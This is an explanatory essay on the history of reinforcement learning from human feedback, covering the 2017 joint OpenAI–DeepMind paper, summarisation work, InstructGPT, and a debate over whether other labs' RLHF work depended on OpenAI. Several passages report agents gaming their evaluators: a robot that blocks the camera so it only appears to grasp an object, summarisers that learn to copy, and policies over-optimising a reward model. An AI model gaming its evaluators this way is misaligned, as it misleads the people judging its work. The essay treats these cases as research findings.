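# How independent human-feedback research outside OpenAI was of OpenAI's work

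## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and OpenAI's papers on it, 2017 to 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The method became widely known through the chat assistant ChatGPT, which OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released in November 2022. By then, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had used the same method to build an assistant called Sparrow. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had also built assistants this way and used them for research.

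It is hard to tell from the dates how much these laboratories took from OpenAI. The 2017 paper that first made the method work at the scale of modern neural networks had three authors from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. A laboratory could build on that paper and take little from OpenAI's later work. It could also take its method from OpenAI's later papers, or hire the people who wrote them. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the method works and when each part appeared.

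### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but for most of what people want from a machine, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can still recognise a good attempt at such tasks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses their judgments to produce the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action or word.

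The process starts with a person (a "labeller") comparing two or more outputs and picking the best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for marks out of ten in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as the policy's outputs changed.

Researchers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. It gives each output a score $r$, and the scores predict the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

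$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap in points between two players giving the probability that one beats the other. Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting it to give high probability to the choices people made, which formally means minimising the average of $-\log P$ over those choices. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers usually fix the zero point by convention.

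In the last step the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. For language models there is nearly always a correction to the score. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the model it started from, the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

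The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that the policy gives much more often than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets by how much.

To illustrate both formulas, suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, one clear and one rambling. At the start it gives the clear answer 20% of the time and the rambling one 80%. The reward model scores the clear answer 2 and the rambling one 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the clear answer with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. The loss $-\log P$ is 0.31 if the labeller chooses the clear answer and 1.31 if the labeller chooses the rambling one, in which case fitting moves the two scores closer together.

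Without a penalty, the best policy would give the clear answer every time, because its reward is 2 and the other answer's is 1. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, the clear answer rises from 20% to about 65%. Both answers then have the same penalised reward, about 1.41, so shifting further gains nothing. The clear answer reaches only about 40% under a heavier penalty of $\beta = 1$, but more than 99.9% under a lighter one of $\beta = 0.1$.

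The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, because the reward model was trained on a limited set of outputs and its scores mean little for outputs very different from those. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful text without the penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling from the language model during training. The method matched or beat RLHF on several tasks, but it came after ChatGPT, and the laboratories discussed here all used a reward model.

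### The joint paper of 2017

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues list Brown at Google Brain, another Google research group, and note that he did the work while at OpenAI. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) presented the work on 12 June in *Learning through human feedback* as the first results of an "ongoing collaboration" between the three researchers at each laboratory. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), dated 13 June, credited DeepMind's safety team and announced plans for more joint work on long-term safety.

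The paper's policies controlled simulated robots in eight tasks and played seven Atari games. None of these tasks involved language. Each policy began by acting at random. Periodically, a person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, rated them equal, or skipped the comparison. Each choice took three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy was still training, and the next clips showed the policy's new behaviour.

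On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons, and the results were uneven. The policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than an ordinary learner trained on the game's score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

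In the best-known result, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI estimated that the robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons.

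"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" mattered because its method needed little human feedback. Earlier systems had needed too much per unit of training to be applied to large networks. In this paper's experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the policy did (Leike and colleagues put it at around 0.1%), and giving all the feedback for a task took between half an hour and five hours. For an Atari game, the paper estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. It traced the basic approach to earlier academic work by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and others, and claimed that its own contribution was to scale the approach up to deep reinforcement learning, which allowed more complex behaviour.

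They also found ways the method could go wrong. When human feedback stopped early in training, a Pong-playing agent learned to keep the ball in play for ever without trying to score. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth.

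The joint paper contains three parts of the full recipe: the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry reward model and the reinforcement learning against it. It has no KL penalty, no pretrained model to start from and no stage in which the policy first imitates good examples. The three parts it contains are as much a part of DeepMind's history as of OpenAI's.

It is less clear who had the idea. The fullest account is in Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He wanted to prove them wrong because the more ambitious safety schemes he had in mind, in which people judge hard tasks with the help of AI assistants, also depended on such training. He first considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him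 to start with real people.

This is one participant's memory, written more than five years later in an essay defending his decision to do the work. He does not mention what Leike, Martic or Legg contributed. DeepMind's announcement lists all six people without specifying who did what. It would be a mistake to treat the paper as an OpenAI invention with DeepMind's name added, or to assume an even split of the work.

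### From games to text

For the next two years, progress on language was slower than Christiano had planned. He had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped him build a prototype on an older type of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around that time. According to Christiano, Irving was even more convinced that language was the domain to study, and in 2018 Irving started a larger team to work on it. The team's first RLHF paper appeared in September 2019.

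Ziegler and colleagues, all at OpenAI, started from a version of GPT-2, a language model already trained to predict text from the web, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They showed labellers four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. Training the model to change its style took only 5,000 of these choices. Labellers then preferred it to the original 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% of the time when the aim was vivid description.

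The KL penalty also first appears in OpenAI's work in this 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who had used it in 2017 and 2019 to keep other text and music models close to their starting point. So this part of the method, which OpenAI kept in every later paper, came from neither OpenAI nor the joint paper. Ziegler and colleagues also mention that Florian Böhm and colleagues were concurrently training a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings.

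The results were weakest for summarization. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written ones. But labellers preferred the copies to the human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit, and liked the output of a program that took the first three sentences even better. The models had learned to copy because labellers rewarded it, though the researchers had not wanted this. The researchers concluded that many labellers had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

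An accident during the project illustrates how strongly the method steers a model. The researchers had instructed labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. While the researchers slept, a code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, and by morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text, in natural English.

The paper's practical lesson was that collecting human judgements continuously while the policy trained made it too hard to notice bad labelling in time. The authors planned to collect them in batches instead. They also released the reward model and training code, along with some of the labels, which matters for any later question of who copied whom.

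Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Irving had left for DeepMind by then, and Christiano led the team. The team sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

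The models were now smaller relatives of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They were first trained to imitate human summaries and then trained against a reward model. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained by imitation alone. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters owed some of its advantage to longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. It also summarised news well, though its summarisation training used only Reddit posts.

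One experiment in the paper became a standard warning against optimising too hard for a reward model. The team trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the results. Quality rose at first, then fell while the predicted reward kept rising, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences. Later researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is the practical reason for using the penalty.

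"Learning to summarize from human feedback" shows that training on human feedback works better than imitating ordinary Reddit summaries. It leaves to later work whether feedback also beats spending the same money on better examples to imitate. The feedback took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team could not afford to collect a similar quantity of high-quality human-written summaries for the imitation model. They published their 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, so anyone could train a reward model without hiring labellers.

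### InstructGPT

Up to this point, OpenAI's human-feedback models had been research projects. According to Christiano, work on the 2020 paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over his team. By then, people had moved between the two laboratories in both directions. Author lists and credits support the outline of Christiano's account: Irving is the last author of the 2019 paper, Stiennon and colleagues thank Irving for guidance on earlier stages, and the InstructGPT paper names Lowe and Leike as team leads.

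InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. GPT-3 predicts how a text will go on, so a user who typed a request might get back a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and drew most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website. The procedure had three stages:

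- Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 prompts).
- Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings (33,000 prompts). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
- The policy trained against the reward model with a KL penalty (31,000 prompts, with no new human labels). The algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017 and which the 2019 and 2020 papers had also used.

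Little of this was new in principle, and Ouyang and colleagues write that they follow the methods of the two earlier papers. The novelty was in the range of tasks, since the 2020 model did only one, while InstructGPT's prompts asked for stories, answers, lists of ideas, rewrites and more. RLHF made the model slightly worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension and translation, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They added a technical fix, mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in during the last stage, which removed most of the decline and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

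Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. In tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The last stage of training for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3, so any company with a large language model had enough computing power to do the same.

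Safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request, and the team found no improvement on bias. During training, the team told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. It left refusals to later work, so the paper did not give other laboratories a method for training an assistant to decline harmful requests.

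OpenAI also borrowed some ideas from other labs. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, a phrase they take from a paper that Amanda Askell and colleagues published at Anthropic in December 2021. Askell is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, for work she did before leaving OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper that Leike wrote with others at DeepMind as the source of the idea that an aligned model acts on its user's intentions.

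### The order of events

InstructGPT is easy to misdate because OpenAI released and described it over more than a year. OpenAI began testing a first version with customers in January 2021, but that version had learned only by imitating written examples. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for customers and described the three stages of training. The paper with the full method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed on 4 March.

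Even then, the product differed from the paper. A footnote in the announcement says that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". A reader's comment under Christiano's essay, citing OpenAI's own index of its models, describes how two later versions were trained. The first, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. The second, text-davinci-003, came out a few days before ChatGPT and used reinforcement learning against a reward model. A competitor who tried OpenAI's models in the middle of 2022 could see what human feedback achieved, while the recipe was in the paper.

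The table lists OpenAI's work in order alongside the main papers from elsewhere, including DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow and Anthropic's first papers.

| Date | Work | Group |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| November 2018 | *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | OpenAI and DeepMind |
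| November 2018 | *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | DeepMind |
| September 2019 | *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* | Böhm and colleagues |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | OpenAI |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | OpenAI |
| December 2021 | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | Anthropic |
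| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT: announcement | OpenAI |
| 4 March 2022 | InstructGPT: paper by Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI |
| March 2022 | *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (GopherCite) | DeepMind |
| April 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Anthropic |
| September 2022 | *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Sparrow) | DeepMind |
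| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI |

### Four ways to depend on another group's work

An entry in the table can be later than another without being based on it. One group's work can depend on another's in at least four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Two lines of work have a **shared origin** when both descend from the same earlier work, here the joint 2017 paper. A later system suggests a shared origin if it cites that paper and uses the same components, such as a reward model fitted to comparisons, but differs from OpenAI's work in what OpenAI added afterwards. The case is stronger when a laboratory's own staff co-wrote the 2017 paper, since they didn't need to learn the method from anyone else.

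**Borrowing** is the use of another group's published method, data or design. Authors often acknowledge it at the relevant step, as Ziegler and colleagues did with the KL penalty. When they don't, other evidence of borrowing includes use of the code OpenAI released in 2019 or the comparisons it released in 2020, or a shared detail too unusual for two groups to have chosen independently. General resemblance is weak evidence, because two laboratories that both use a KL penalty may each have taken it from Jaques. Publication dates help rule out borrowing, but not completely, because researchers share drafts before publication. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, thank Leike, who was then at DeepMind, for comments on their draft.

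Through **staff movement**, people who change employer bring knowledge and research aims with them. Author lists and affiliation notes can prove that a person moved, but not what the move changed. Establishing that requires knowing what the new employer was already doing or planning. Not all of a researcher's ideas come from their last employer, either. Christiano dates his first writing on this approach to 2015, two years before he began full-time at OpenAI.

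**Influence by example** occurs when a rival's visible success changes what a laboratory is willing to fund or release. It may not change the method, so technical papers are unlikely to show it. Better evidence would be a project that the laboratory started, enlarged or released soon after the rival's success, or testimony from the people who made the decision. The success must also come before the decision it influenced. ChatGPT cannot have prompted research finished before its release on 30 November 2022, although it may well have changed what laboratories did with the results. InstructGPT, public since January 2022, could have influenced the decisions behind Sparrow.

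## Three views of what the other labs' work shows

The debate about where the other labs' work came from began as a debate about blame. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his years of work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about advanced AI, objected in the comments. He thought RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and so helped start a race between Google and Microsoft. How responsible OpenAI's researchers were for that race depends on whether someone else would have done the same work, and the other labs were the obvious candidates.

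Habryka thought the other labs had shown no sign of doing human-feedback research independently, while Christiano thought somebody would have done it anyway. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, gave a third view in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He agreed that other people were ready to build something like ChatGPT, but pointed out that they belonged to the same circle as the people who did build it.

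### Habryka: nobody unconnected was doing it

Habryka saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He reasoned that if such a valuable method had been easy to adopt, other companies would have been using it. Yet, he wrote, "no other research lab focused on capabilities had set up their own RLHF pipeline". (Capabilities research aims to make AI more powerful, as opposed to safer.) He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years. The longer gap helps his case, because competitors had more time to adopt RLHF.

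He made an exception for Anthropic but then discounted it because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He took Anthropic's assistants as evidence of what OpenAI's former researchers did next, but not of what researchers without that connection would have done. He told Christiano that better evidence would come from RLHF teams at organisations that had not grown out of Christiano's own involvement and whose views were not entangled with his. A laboratory that employed none of Christiano's former colleagues could still fail the second condition if its researchers took up RLHF because his writing had persuaded them.

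Habryka also accused the method's defenders of inconsistency. He said that during two years of arguments, they had told him their work mattered because it might well not happen without them. He argued that they could not now say the harm would have come anyway. Christiano replied that he had never expected RLHF to go undone. He had thought it worth doing early so that researchers could start sooner on whatever came next.

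Habryka's claim about pipelines is wrong about the dates. DeepMind published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, and GopherCite six months before Sparrow. The claim can be defended only by changing it to mean that every laboratory with a pipeline had some tie to Christiano. DeepMind fits that version, because Irving had led OpenAI's language work before he moved there, and DeepMind researchers had written the 2017 paper with Christiano. But the revised claim treats all ties alike, so it counts the joint paper against DeepMind's independence even though DeepMind's own staff helped write it.

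### Christiano: someone would have done it when it paid

Christiano wrote that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it later, when it did. On this view, the lack of other pipelines in 2022 is unsurprising, because language models had only just become good enough for the method to be worth much money. He pointed out that the models themselves had improved a great deal between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the gap between the two releases was not simply a period in which everyone overlooked RLHF. He attributed his wider disagreement with Habryka to temperament, because he tends to think that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka sees a larger role for chance.

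So the absence of other pipelines is, on its own, weak evidence for either man's view. Habryka would expect it if nobody else was interested, and Christiano would expect it if nobody else was interested yet.

Christiano named John Schulman as someone who would have filled the gap. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman, an OpenAI founder and reinforcement learning specialist, had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought he would have done so even if RLHF had not existed, and would then have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced. He said that Schulman also cared about safety and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

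When Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, Schulman was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman describing it as a safety project, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and says this helped attract several safety-minded researchers. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". A colleague from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's post, recalls telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously a bad one.

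Habryka was right that Schulman's project had a safety rationale. But the project also went ahead despite a colleague's objection that WebGPT would do little for safety, which is roughly what Christiano would have predicted. Habryka, though, had in mind a warning that the work would do harm. Nobody has reported how Schulman responded to that.

Schulman is an odd example for the question of independence because he was at OpenAI from the beginning. If he would have reached RLHF without Christiano, then Christiano was replaceable inside OpenAI, but OpenAI itself may not have been. To show that it was, Christiano needs to point to somebody at another company.

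### Whether cruder methods would have been enough

Christiano also argued in his defence that the most likely world without RLHF is one where people tried it and found that cruder methods worked as well. If so, the lack of other RLHF teams matters less, because a competitor could have made a popular chatbot with another method.

The main alternative is imitation, and Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue. In his view, it succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He had seen comparisons of OpenAI's two preceding models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which suggested that reinforcement learning brought a real but modest gain. He also said his team had discussed at the time the possibility that later models might predict human judgements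 so well that nobody would need to collect them.

Habryka thought that imitation would have been far more painful in practice, especially for stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things. Within weeks he suggested that Sydney, the often hostile chat assistant that Microsoft released for Bing in February 2023, might be new evidence. He thought Sydney was economically unviable. If the writer Gwern had guessed correctly that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, he argued, then RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, which this commenter had not seen in text-davinci-002 or in Google's dialogue model LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. The whole exchange rested on a guess about Microsoft's methods, so Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

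Ngo agrees with Habryka and adds a result from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, in which contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. He describes the larger model as already trained on written examples, which would mean that RLHF had far outperformed imitation. But Ouyang and colleagues made that comparison with the original GPT-3, which had no such training, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, told Ngo that the figure probably overstates the benefit of RLHF because OpenAI had trained the model to please its labellers, and he accepts that correcting for this could reduce it a lot. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence of RLHF left the result out.

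OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper is better evidence against Christiano, because a model trained with human feedback beat a much larger one trained to imitate examples. For summaries, imitation was therefore a worse substitute for feedback than he suggests, at least when the examples were ordinary ones. It is unknown how much worse a chatbot would be if it were trained by imitation instead of feedback.

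People in the discussion also disagree about whether training text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated outputs was a form of reinforcement learning or supervised training. The method uses human feedback but has no reward model for the policy to train against, so it falls outside the usual meaning of RLHF. Anyone looking for outside companies close to OpenAI's method has to decide whether to count one that trained models this way.

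Christiano acknowledges that his case for having done the work is weaker if, as he believes, others would have done it. In his view, the most compelling argument against his impact is that the research RLHF was meant to prepare for did not work at the time. That research included debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and methods that break a hard task into easier parts. He had expected interesting results from one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was off by about two orders of magnitude in model size. Safety researchers would therefore have lost little by waiting for someone else to build RLHF.

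He thought the more serious charge against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all. Critics of Anthropic's founders have since developed this charge. Several of those founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and the critics argue that no other company was then willing to spend so much on training models on text. Google's leadership, for instance, committed large resources only after ChatGPT. The same critics concede that whichever company came first would probably have tuned its models to behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. Together, these claims are awkward for both Habryka and Christiano, because they suggest that RLHF was replaceable once large language models existed, and that the models themselves might have come years later without the same people.

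### Ngo: the replacements were the same people

Ngo criticizes the excuse that someone else would have done it. He expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch to themselves this way, though he admits that he does not remember clearly. He writes that the main candidates for "someone else" were other researchers who said they were motivated by safety and were using the same excuse. His best single example, given in the comments, is that people from the AI safety community were deeply involved in all three of the systems like ChatGPT that existed in 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

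Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI releases a chatbot today, a second laboratory staffed from the same community would have released one in six months, and the first company with no ties to that community would have taken three years. OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is six months, because the chatbot would have come that much later without it. The community's contribution is three years. If the second laboratory had been ready on the same day, neither laboratory's choice would have made a difference, so each one's contribution would be zero, while the community's would still be three years.

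A comment under Christiano's essay describes the reverse case. If two founders are both essential to a company, each one's counterfactual contribution is the whole company, so adding the two counts it twice. Adding up individual contributions can therefore overstate or understate what a group did. Ngo recommends that people in this position assume they are choosing for many others as well, because colleagues copy one another's decisions and people who reason alike often reach the same one independently.

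The argument depends on the third number in the example, the time until an outsider arrives. Ngo does not estimate it, though he thinks an outsider would have arrived eventually. The journalist Karen Hao has written that OpenAI's approach could only have arisen at OpenAI. Ngo disagrees with her about large language models, because he thinks the steadily falling cost of computing would have led others to them. His community was about as replaceable as any single laboratory in it if the outsiders were six months behind, but it was responsible for nearly everything that followed if they were a decade behind.

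### Replies from people who were there

The most useful reply to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check. Marks agreed that he would have made Christiano's choices, and that many of Ngo's examples of safety work speeding up AI were correct. But he thought it nearly inevitable that progress on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) would also make AI easier to sell, since many of the faults that put customers off are alignment faults. He wanted Ngo to weigh that downside against the benefits. He also defended the decision to study RLHF before debate, because if debate had seemed to work, nobody could have known whether the debating helped or whether human labels alone would have done as well.

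Marks also said that companies can often reassign researchers with no special interest in safety to alignment work on products. This partly supports Christiano, because it implies that a company that wanted RLHF would not have needed safety researchers to build it. However, Marks was speaking of companies that already have the method. Christiano himself says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical.

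Ngo declined to do the accounting that Marks asked for. He does not believe anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and says his real complaint is about how people reasoned. His position on trust and motives is coherent, but we cannot learn from his essay how much later the same technology would have arrived, even if he is right about who built it.

Other replies raise doubts about whether "the community" could decide anything. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 says staff there guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science fiction. Relaxing this took months of internal pressure, and the resistance came mainly from middle managers. Staff also gained more status by distrusting rival labs than by proposing to work with them on safety. If this account is typical, the safety researchers at the three companies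 were in no position to agree to hold back.

They also disagreed with each other. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed scaling up language models inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. The member of the reinforcement learning team who had argued against WebGPT's rationale said that Ngo's account described real trends but not his own reasoning. Ngo could reply that this is his point, since he calls the outcome a colossal failure of coordination. But failing to coordinate is different from making a choice, and the invented example above treats the community as if it could have chosen.

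*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a response to an earlier post of Ngo's, makes the same objection with numbers. If it takes half of a laboratory's staff to win an internal fight and safety-minded people make up 5%, they have little power to underestimate. The essay also argues that restraint by the three companies would not have held for long. On an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and a year later a model from Elon Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3. These figures show how quickly rivals could catch up after ChatGPT had shown there was a market. They are poor evidence about what Meta or xAI, which was founded after ChatGPT's release, would have done without that demonstration.

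A blunter commenter told Ngo that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and university researchers would still have made progress, though more slowly and with less focus. Another commenter put the delay at two to four years at most. Neither offered evidence that any of these groups was working towards RLHF in particular.

In one imagined history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, and the big cloud companies introduce language models years later as a dull business service. At first nobody pays for human comparisons, because they are expensive and a list of banned words is cheap. The companies later start training on human preferences to reduce customer complaints. This history fits Christiano's prediction that RLHF would come once it was profitable. In it, the first companies to build powerful models are also much less interested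 in safety.

People who argue about what would have happened "without" safety researchers often have different histories in mind. The imagined history removes the safety community, whereas Ngo asks what would have happened if its members had existed but refused to build. In Ngo's version, Christiano, Irving and Amodei still write about the dangers and could spend their time on other research. One commenter who made this distinction concluded that the community had probably not left alignment worse off than if it had never existed, but might well have done worse than it could have.

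### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements come down to what particular laboratories were doing before ChatGPT, and the record can narrow them.

According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind researchers were using human feedback in 2018 and 2019 to teach characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions, but it took Irving's arrival to start a real push towards large language models. If DeepMind would soon have applied human feedback to language models without him, its work is the independent case that Habryka asked for, at least with respect to OpenAI. If it needed Irving, Sparrow is largely a product of staff movement.

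Irving could have brought an aim with him and still used DeepMind's methods to pursue it, so what Sparrow took from OpenAI's papers is a separate question. Sparrow's reward models and training procedure might come from the shared 2017 paper or from details that OpenAI added in 2019 and 2020. The answer matters a good deal for Habryka's argument but hardly at all for Ngo's, because Ngo counts both teams as one community.

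Anthropic is very weak evidence that people with no ties to OpenAI would have found RLHF, for the reason Habryka gave. But by 2021 it was a separate company with its own money and models, and it could have continued if OpenAI had dropped RLHF that year. Its existence therefore suggests that work on RLHF did not depend entirely on OpenAI as a company after 2021, but doesn't show how much it depended on people who had worked there.

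The remaining question is whether anyone without such ties was close. Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019, and Google had a capable dialogue model that did not use RLHF. A convincing outsider would have had both a large language model and a working way to train it on human judgements. Because ChatGPT gave everyone a reason to combine the two, the outsider would also have needed a reason to do so before its release.

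## DeepMind's own work on human feedback and the arrival of Geoffrey Irving

DeepMind had been publishing research on human feedback for more than two years when Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI in autumn 2019. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, who worked on the joint 2017 paper for DeepMind, had all kept working on the method. But they had applied it to games and simulated worlds. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, doubted that a model trained only on text could get very far.

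### Atari again, with demonstrations

The collaboration with OpenAI continued after the 2017 paper. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call that paper the "direct predecessor" of their *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Four of the six authors, including Leike and Legg, worked at DeepMind. The other two, Dario Amodei and Irving, were at OpenAI, so Irving had written a paper with DeepMind's human-feedback researchers a year before he joined them.

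The new paper addressed a weakness of the original method. A policy that starts by acting at random may do nothing worth rewarding for a very long time, so labellers see almost no difference between clips of its play. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player before anyone compared its clips.

They tried this on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons for each. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven games. Without the recordings, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that demand a lot of exploration. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Most of the comparisons came from a program that consulted the game's real score, which let the researchers run many more experiments. Results with human labellers were usually similar, but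 clearly worse in three games. Labellers tended to favour clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring, and this trapped it in pointless repetition.

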